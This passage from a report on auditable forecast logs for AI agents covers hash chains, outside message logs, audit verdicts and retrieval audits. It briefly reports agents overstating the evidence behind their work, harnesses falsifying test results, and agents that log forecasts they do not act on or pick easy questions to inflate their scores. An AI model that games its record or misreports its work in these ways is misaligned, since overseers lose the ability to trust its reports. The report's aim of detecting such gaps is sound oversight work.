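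A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model messages therefore contained the false result, but the outside log of programs showed that the test had ended with an error. This exposed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed. If the purchasing agent's harness falsely reported to the model that the bearings had arrived, a copy of the model's messages would repeat the error, and the manager would need the warehouse register to find it.

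The company that runs the outside log could alter it too, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own stored copies of 708 calls. All of them matched the log exactly. Such copies can reveal tampering by the log's operator, provided they still exist when a dispute begins.

These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The same method should work for forecasts the agent submits in a fixed format, since software can compare the order, the probability and the time. Forecasts written in ordinary prose are harder to match because somebody has to recognise them first.

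### "This log contains every forecast the agent made in March"

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* offers a way to decide what such evidence proves. Zhao argues that a claim can be checked only if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim about the March log fixes only the period. It doesn't specify whether "Halden will probably deliver" counts as a forecast, or which record besides the log could show that a forecast is missing.

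A checkable version could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy, version 1 | If a model reply gives a probability for a delivery or a price, the log contains that probability by the end of the day |
| Actions and period | All model replies to the purchasing agent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The forecast log, written by the harness; copies of all model replies, written by software that the IT department runs |
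| Rule | One probability without an entry contradicts the claim. Support requires complete copies and an entry for every probability in them |

Zhao allows three verdicts. The evidence *contradicts* the claim if it shows even one violation. It *supports* the claim only if it shows that every relevant action was recorded and followed the policy. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

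| Evidence about March | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's settings require a forecast for every order | Undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent did |
| The log's chain, signatures and timestamps are all valid | Undecidable | The harness may have left out a forecast |
| The order system lists 40 orders, and the log has forecasts for 38 | Undecidable | The agent may have placed two orders without making a forecast |
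| A reply of 9 March gives the gaskets a 70% chance, and the log has no such entry | Contradicted | One missing forecast is enough |
| Every copied reply matches, but the IT department lost the copies for 14 March | Undecidable | A reply on that day may contain another forecast |
| The copies are complete, and every probability in them has an entry | Supported | No reply is left that could contain a missing forecast |

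A valid chain can't support the claim even if the manager holds its last fingerprint, because a forecast the harness never logged doesn't change that fingerprint.

The order system's evidence would contradict a different claim, that the log contains a forecast for every order. The manager may prefer to check that claim, since a missing forecast is a problem whether the agent didn't make it or the harness didn't log it. She would still need the copies of the model's replies to check for forecasts behind decisions not to order.

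A second record also has to identify who acted. In an example Zhao constructed, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable, because a person could have sent it from the same account. If several agents share one connection to the model, the IT department's software should record which agent made each call.

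Supporting the claim that an agent's log is complete is much harder than contradicting it. Every model call has to pass through the IT department's software, and Dai and colleagues ensured this by blocking all other network connections. Somebody also has to find every probability in the replies, and a program that searches for percentages would miss "four chances in five". The provider may also withhold some of the model's reasoning, which would then be missing from the software's copies. A company can avoid most of these problems by claiming only that the log contains every forecast submitted through the forecasting tool, but that claim doesn't cover estimates the agent made and used without submitting them.

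### What the extra records cost

Hash chains and commitments take little computing time and storage. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. The researchers estimated that publishing one fingerprint for every 100 entries would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on the Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower price, a purchasing agent that publishes one fingerprint a day would pay less than a dollar a year.

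Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. The same paper concludes that a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal checks. Two companies that agree in advance on whom to trust can use a timestamp authority or a transparency log, which is a third-party list that accepts new entries but no changes. A public blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute never made such an agreement. For the purchasing agent, a daily email to an outside auditor may be enough.

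An outside log of all model messages takes extra storage space. The one in *Hearsay* needed to be about 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but it was 2.78 times as large because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. Each record format also needed its own comparison rules.

### Privacy and deletion

An outside log is also a second copy of everything the agent read, including Halden's prices and employees' emails. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim and limiting who can see them and for how long. To check for missing forecasts, the IT department could keep only the order number, the probability and the time. Auditors couldn't then look for forecasts the software failed to recognise.

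The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each log entry with its own key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries and keep the rest secret. It also combines the fingerprints of 100 entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the company has to reveal only about seven other fingerprints and none of the other entries' contents. However, anyone who obtains the batch key can calculate all the individual keys and read every entry in the batch.

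Fingerprints can give away a forecast. A competitor who guesses the wording of the bearings entry could calculate the fingerprint for each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random string to every entry and keeping it secret until the company reveals the forecast.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that is designed to be unchangeable but still lets personal data be deleted, as some laws require. It stores the encrypted contents separately from the fingerprints. Deleting the contents leaves the row in place and adds a new row to record the deletion. The chain stays valid because the row's fingerprint was calculated from a digest of the contents, not from the encrypted copy. Kodathala notes that somebody with full access could still rewrite the entire chain, which could be detected only by comparing it with a fingerprint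 held elsewhere.

Destroying the encryption key has a similar effect. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the company would have to destroy the batch key, since anyone who has it can recreate the key to a single entry. The company would also have to protect the remaining entries with a new batch key. Whether this satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining fields reveal.

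Deletion should not become a way to hide failed forecasts. Suppose an entry gives a 90% chance that a named employee at Halden will confirm an order by Friday, and no confirmation comes. If the employee asks for their data to be deleted, the harness can remove the name and the text but keep the 90%, the outcome and the Brier score of 0.81. This requires storing those fields separately from the start. The manager should be able to see how many entries have had their text deleted and how those forecasts scored.

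### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". Zhao reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 set the current start dates. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products, such as medical devices.

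An agent that forecasts which job applicants will perform well is probably a high-risk system, so its developers have a legal reason to plan their logs now. An agent that orders bearings probably isn't covered. But Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, and it doesn't require hash chains or outside timestamps. A company might therefore comply with a log that only its own harness writes.

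Technical standards may fill in some of the details. In September 2026 an international logging standard was in final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires audit records in which tampering is detectable, though it creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A forecast log with only these fields could show that the purchasing agent submitted a forecast about Halden at 09:40 on 2 March without showing that the forecast was 80%.

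## What the cases share, where they differ, and a design that follows

No law or standard yet specifies how to build a forecast log, so a company has to choose who writes the entries, who judges how each forecast turned out, and what the agent reads before its next forecast. Existing systems differ widely on all three choices.

| Case | Who writes the entry | Who decides the outcome | What gets lost | What the agent sees later | Who could notice a gap |
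|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSim | The simulation, from the agent's submissions | Another model, using the known answer | Earlier forecasts, in the state file | Latest forecasts, its notes, past outcomes | Anyone with the state file, which lists every question |
| Forecast-Dojo | The agent writes the notebook; the test software stores each forecast | The prediction market | Earlier probabilities, in the notebook | Its last notebook, no outcomes | The researchers, who fixed the questions and dates |
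| Live-Evo | The agent's model | The benchmark | Probabilities and all the good forecasts | A few points of advice | Nobody, from the memory alone |
| ForecastCompass | The agent's model | The benchmark | Probabilities, outcomes, individual questions | Factors and calibration advice for the type of question | Nobody, from the memory alone |
| Self-graded memory | The agent | The agent | The true result | Similar past answers with its own grades | Only someone with the right answers |
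| Ability.ai's seven agents | The forecasting agents | The same agents, from web pages | Questions they considered but didn't log | Lessons, calibration advice, hypotheses with win rates | Nobody, for questions they never logged |
| Metaculus bot contest | Metaculus, from the bots' submissions | Metaculus | Nothing that affects the score | Whatever the bot's maker saves | Metaculus, which has the question list |
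| OverclaimBench | The agent, in its report | A program that checks which files it read | Often, any mention of unread files | Not part of the test | The researchers, who have the tool calls |
| Hearsay | The harness | Not part of the test | Some of the model's replies | Not part of the test | Whoever holds the outside log |

Whenever someone noticed a gap in a record, they had a list from another source to check it against. Goel and colleagues could tell that one model had skipped most of FutureSim's questions because the simulation listed them all. Smyth and colleagues had the tool calls, and Dai and colleagues had an outside log of the model's messages. When Dai and colleagues gave models both the outside log and the harness's record, the models were hardly better at naming the fault in a run. The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested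 on anything beyond the agent's own words. A simple program that compared the two records found nearly every alteration.

The text that agents keep for their own use tends to lose the old probabilities. Contest organisers and test software keep the most complete lists of forecasts, but don't use them to help the agent forecast.

### Where the builders disagree

Curated lessons have better forecasting results than logs. ForecastCompass beat a memory that stored whole past forecasts in all four of Chang and colleagues' comparisons. Its lessons also transferred from one model to another, so they can remain useful after a change of model. But nobody can calculate a hit rate from lessons, or tell from a lesson alone whether it came from bad luck. Nakayashiki found that lessons from chance failures misled several models even when they were also given the full totals. Context space is limited, but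 there is room on disk for both lessons and logs, so a company can keep both and decide separately what the agent reads.

Builders also disagree about whether to show the agent its earlier forecast. In tests by Ye and colleagues, carrying a notebook forward made forecasts cheaper. Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer keeps a model from overreacting to criticism but also makes it more confident without new evidence. Bosse and colleagues compromise with a prompt that shows the agent forecasts on related subquestions and warns it not to "anchor to them too much". The warning is easy to add, but the model has to judge how much anchoring is too much.

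The choice may matter less than the amount of new evidence. In Forecast-Dojo, agents without a notebook improved their Brier score by 0.007 between dates when little new evidence had appeared and by 0.071 when a lot had. The pattern was similar for agents with a notebook.

Overconfidence can be corrected with written advice, which can change the agent's reasoning as well as the probability it gives, or with a formula, which the agent can't ignore. Vyborov (2026), in *Agents that improve without retraining*, reports that two of the five agents he compared moved in the opposite direction to their advice, and calls this the open problem. A formula, however, fits only the model whose forecasts produced it. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research agents, the agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave higher probabilities than the results justified,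 while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave lower ones. A company that switched from a model in one pair to a model in the other and kept the old formula would make the forecasts worse.

A public log lets outsiders save copies and catch later changes, which is a good reason for the seven agents' public dashboard. A private log keeps Halden's prices confidential. It also stops forecasters from copying each other, which is why Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. If a purchasing agent's log were public, Halden might also react to a forecast about itself. The company can get much of the benefit of both kinds of log by giving an outsider the fingerprint of each forecast immediately and the contents after the outcome.

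### A log, a lesson store and an outside list of questions

The following design is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The design starts with the list of questions. Whenever an employee requests goods worth more than 5,000 euros, the company's order system opens a numbered question about the delivery. The system does this before the agent decides whether to place a backup order, so the question is on the list even if the agent decides against one. If the log has forecasts for questions 0411 and 0413 but not for 0412, anyone who compares it with the order system's list can see that a forecast is missing.

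The IT department runs the server that holds the forecast log. The agent can submit forecasts and read old ones but can't change them. Zhao similarly recommends sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own record. The order system refuses any order whose question has no forecast. Nakayashiki's study used a similar safeguard, a program that would not call any model until it had verified that the study plan was public and timestamped.

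*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides some evidence for blocking an agent's wrong steps and not just reminding it of the right ones. In simulated procurement projects, the agent had to carry out each step once and in order while the user changed the plan. Working from the conversation alone, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of the projects without error. It completed 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% with a direct instruction at every turn, and 98% with software that refused wrong steps. The differences shrank when the model reasoned before each turn. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when to act, showing it the record worked at least as well as enforcement, and enforcement made a smaller model perform worse than it did with the conversation alone. So the software should enforce requirements that are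 simple to check, such as whether a forecast exists. Where judgement is needed, such as in deciding what past errors imply for the next order, it should only show the agent the relevant record.

A program with no access to the forecast resolves each question by reading the source named in the criteria. If the source is missing or ambiguous, a warehouse employee decides, also without seeing the forecast. This keeps the resolver's errors separate from the agent's, and Asadolahi and colleagues showed that this separation is essential for correcting inflated grades.

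The agent can write, revise and delete lessons in a separate store, but each lesson must list the numbers of the log entries it is based on. The log software adds the current counts for those suppliers or question types, so the agent doesn't have to remember how often the problem occurred.

### One forecast from start to finish

The order system words each question from a template, so the agent can't make it vague. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has a good example of the precision needed, a question on whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The answer comes from the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August, which prevents an argument if the office later revises its figures. For the same reason, the answer for the bearings comes from the warehouse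 register as it stands at the deadline.

| Time | Step | Written by | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:31 | Question | Order system | No. 0412; regular supplier; Halden delivers all 4,000 bearings of order 1187 by 20 March, 17:00 UTC; source: warehouse register |
| 2 March, 09:40 | Forecast | Log software, from the agent's submission | 80%; no backup order; main reason: Halden's email confirming capacity; reference forecast 92% |
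| 12 March, 11:25 | Revision | Log software, from the agent's submission | Fresh estimate 25%, final forecast 35%; new evidence: Halden's warning |
| 20 March, 17:00 | Resolution | Program that reads the register | 3,100 units accepted; No |
| 20 March, 17:01 | Brier scores | Log software | 0.64 for the forecast of 2 March; 0.12 for the last forecast; 0.85 for the reference |
| 23 March, 10:15 | Lesson | Agent | "Ask Halden for a dispatch date a week before the deadline"; cites 0412 |

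The manager receives a fingerprint of the entry after the forecast and again after the revision. The 80% forecast is the one that counts for this decision, because it was in force when the agent turned down the backup order. The log also keeps the 35% forecast and its score, since they show how well the agent responded to the warning.

The reference forecast is Halden's record at the time, eleven of twelve orders on time. It scored even worse than the agent's forecast. One delivery shows very little, but after a hundred the manager can see whether the agent forecasts better than the supplier's record alone.

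When the agent later reads its lesson, the software shows Halden's record beside it, which is 11 of 13 orders delivered on time. Without that count, an agent could easily conclude from the lesson that Halden is usually late.

### What the agent reads before the next forecast

In June the agent considers ordering gaskets from Halden, and the order system opens question 0655. Before forecasting, the agent may look up evidence about the delivery and read lessons about what to check. ForecastCompass gives its lessons at this stage, and withholding them would probably lose much of their benefit. The agent should not yet see its own old probabilities, its hit rate, or any advice to be more or less confident.

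Halden's on-time record belongs in this first stage because it is evidence about Halden. The scaffold in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) also has agents estimate a base probability before adjusting it for particular factors. Its agents still chose different data for the same type of calculation, so it would be safer for the harness to supply the on-time rate. The agent's own hit rate is evidence about the agent. If the agent saw it before making its first forecast, it might quietly lower that forecast, and the log would no longer show how overconfident the agent is without help.

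Suppose the agent's fresh forecast is 80%. The harness logs it and then shows the results for all comparable entries: "Regular suppliers, forecasts of 70 to 90%: 60 forecasts, average 82%, 41 on time (68%)." No retrieval step can distort this line, because it covers every comparable entry. The software also calculates a simple correction. The average forecast of 82% has odds of 4.56:1, but 41 on time out of 60 gives odds of 2.16:1, so the correction multiplies the odds by 0.47. This would lower the agent's forecast from 80% (4:1) to 65% (1.9:1).

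The agent sees individual cases only after that. The harness picks the closest entries separately from the punctual and the late deliveries, in roughly the proportion found in the full set. With six cases, it shows four punctual deliveries and two late ones, and adds a note that 17 other late deliveries are on file. Suppose one of the late deliveries was also an order of gaskets and the agent settles on 70%.

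This changes whether the agent should buy a backup, which costs 2,000 euros. At 80%, the expected loss without a backup is 1,400 euros, less than the backup costs. At 70% the expected loss is 2,100 euros, and at 65% it is 2,450 euros, so in both cases the agent should buy the backup.

The log keeps the 80%, the 65% and the 70%, and the company decides beforehand which one counts. The software should not apply the correction to the 70%, because the agent has already taken its record into account. After a few hundred forecasts, the company can tell from the scores whether the agent or the formula corrects better, so it doesn't need to settle that in advance.

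How the harness words the totals may matter too. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) gave models a summary of a memory store that showed the number of entries in each state but not their contents. The models had to judge whether the store held an outdated or cancelled entry that mattered for a question. When the summary counted cancelled plans without naming them, three stronger models could use the count, but GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. "New suppliers: 7 of 10 late" is therefore safer than "7 late deliveries on file". Mullick and Tüzün also found that every reader they tested was limited by what was recorded in the store, which suggests that the log should record the type of supplier from the start.

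### Auditing what retrieval leaves out

Even when the totals are displayed, the individual cases can mislead, so somebody should check which ones the agent sees. Suppose the log has 200 comparable entries, of which 60 (30%) are misses. Over three months, retrieval has shown the agent 50 different entries from this set, of which only 5 (10%) were misses.

If retrieval were unrelated to the outcome, about 30% of the 50 entries, or 15, should have been misses. To judge whether 5 is surprisingly few, let $N$ be the number of comparable entries, $M$ the number of misses among them and $n$ the number retrieved. The standard deviation of the number of misses retrieved is

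$$\sqrt{n\,\frac{M}{N}\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)\frac{N-n}{N-1}} = \sqrt{50 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times \frac{150}{199}} \approx 2.8$$

The last fraction under the root accounts for each entry counting only once. The shortfall of 10 is about 3.6 standard deviations. An auditor would find 5 or fewer misses by chance alone in roughly one in 6,000 such audits.

This result doesn't prove that retrieval favours successes, because the 200 entries may not have been equally relevant. Suppose 150 concern regular suppliers, with 18 misses, and 50 concern new suppliers, with 42 misses. If the agent dealt only with regular suppliers that quarter, good retrieval would have returned only entries about them. We would then expect 50 × 18/150 = 6 misses among the 50 retrieved entries, so finding 5 would be normal.

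The auditor therefore has to match entries for relevance first. For each group of similar entries, she calculates the expected misses and the variance separately and adds them up. If 40 of the retrieved entries concerned regular suppliers and 10 concerned new ones, the expected number of misses is 4.8 + 8.4 = 13.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Five misses would then be about 4 standard deviations below the expected number, so here matching strengthens the case against retrieval.

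The groups must use only facts known before the outcome, such as the type of supplier, the size of the order and the stated probability. An auditor who could define relevance afterwards could explain away almost any shortfall. The auditor should also leave out entries that hadn't yet resolved when the agent searched. The audit counts each entry once, because otherwise one punctual delivery that came up twenty times would look like twenty pieces of evidence. The auditor should separately check how many times the agent saw each entry, since repetition may also influence the agent.

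A shortfall that remains after matching may occur because entries about late deliveries are worded differently. The harness can fix this by searching only the fields written before the outcome, where hits and misses look alike. Until then, the totals the agent sees before the cases limit the damage.

### What the design can't prevent

An agent may act on an expectation that it never logs. For example, it could log a 95% chance of on-time delivery because it needs a forecast to place the order, while describing the delivery as doubtful in its working text. Comparing its decisions with its logged forecasts can partly check for this. If a backup costs 2,000 euros and a delay costs 7,000, buying the backup makes sense only if the chance of a late delivery is above 29%. An agent that keeps forecasting 95% and buying backups anyway is probably not using the forecasts it logs.

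*rTaste* found that research agents forecast their own experiments no measurably better than a model that had read only the registered plans and the underlying paper. The Brier scores differed by 0.006, which could easily be chance. This offers some reassurance, because the agents had seen more than they wrote down, yet the extra information didn't visibly improve their forecasts. The average forecast of six models that read the plans scored better than the agents, at 0.179 against 0.192. A company could ask another model or two to forecast from the log entry alone, then look more closely at orders where their forecasts differ sharply from the agent's.

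An agent can still choose safe questions wherever the order system doesn't supply the question. In FutureSim, DeepSeek V4 Pro often named answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. But an agent that writes its own yes-or-no questions could make easy predictions of that kind and get an excellent average. The reference forecast helps because it will score about as well as the agent on an easy question.

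Scores cover only the forecasts that agents make, so they can't show which questions the agents missed. Vyborov searched his agents' store of 56,347 hypotheses for the much-discussed theory that central banks are moving away from the dollar. He found only unrelated material, and none of the agents' forecasts had touched on the theory. Similarly, the purchasing agent could have a perfect record on deliveries without ever considering whether Halden might go bankrupt. A person has to add such questions to the order system's list from time to time.

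The log will also stay small for a long time. The Good Judgment Project resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect even good forecasters to beat an active prediction market by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score, a difference that takes hundreds of questions to detect. A narrower group of comparable entries is more relevant but gives a less reliable hit rate. For the gaskets, 60 forecasts for regular suppliers are probably more useful than 13 for Halden alone, but the company should make that judgement before it sees the results.

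FutureSearch found that agents whose forecasts are consistent tend to be more accurate, so consistency can help rank agents before any question resolves. It can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes, though, because a consistent agent may still be badly overconfident.

Two forecasts for each of 400 orders would also cost about $3,100 a year, at the $3.90 per forecast that Ye and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 with a notebook. That is reasonable if the forecasts prevent even one 7,000-euro delay, but a company might prefer a cheaper model for small orders.

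Running out of money can corrupt the log. One team in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions. The software then silently submitted 50% for every later question. In a forecast log, those entries would look like real uncertainty. The software should record "no forecast: budget exhausted" instead, and the manager should see how often that happens.

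### Training the model to be calibrated

Some researchers would correct overconfidence by training the model itself. If training makes the model's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, the agent has less need to look up its hit rate before every order.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, show that this can work. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights, on 7,076 questions about news events. The model wrote several forecasts for each question, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that scored better than the average for that question. A separate resolver decided the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. On 965 new questions, training with the log score cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 11.0 to 4.3 percentage points. The Brier score improved from 0.186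 to 0.165.

The choice of score mattered, although all five tested are proper. The calibration gap fell only to 9.5 points with a score that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. Most of the comparison uses one training run per score, so the ranking of the better scores is uncertain.

Training for calibration doesn't have to make the answers worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for a correct answer with a penalty based on the Brier score. One might worry that a model would choose answers it knows are wrong and state 0% confidence to avoid the penalty. But if an answer has a chance $c$ of being right and the model states that probability honestly, its expected reward is

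$$c - c(1-c) = c^2$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

A new agent with an empty log can therefore start with a model that is already calibrated, which is clearly better than nothing. But that calibration may not carry over to the purchasing agent's work. In Turtel and colleagues' data, the answer was Yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, and training shifted many forecasts towards lower probabilities. The model may have partly learned that most possible events in the news don't happen. Most deliveries do arrive on time, so the same model might be too pessimistic about them, and the agent would need a record of deliveries to find out.

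The agent also can't learn from trained calibration that Halden has been late twice, or that gaskets take longer than bearings. The company may replace the model within months, and *rTaste* found that even the models of late 2026 err in different directions.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing training with an external correction, using the same data, model and computing budget. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much one adds to the other. Training also needs resolved forecasts, which a good log could supply. However, an agent trained on deliveries it can influence would have an incentive to make its forecasts come true.

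If the agent's probabilities match the results over several hundred deliveries, the company could reasonably stop showing the agent its hit rate before each order. It should still keep the log, because the next model may be less well calibrated.
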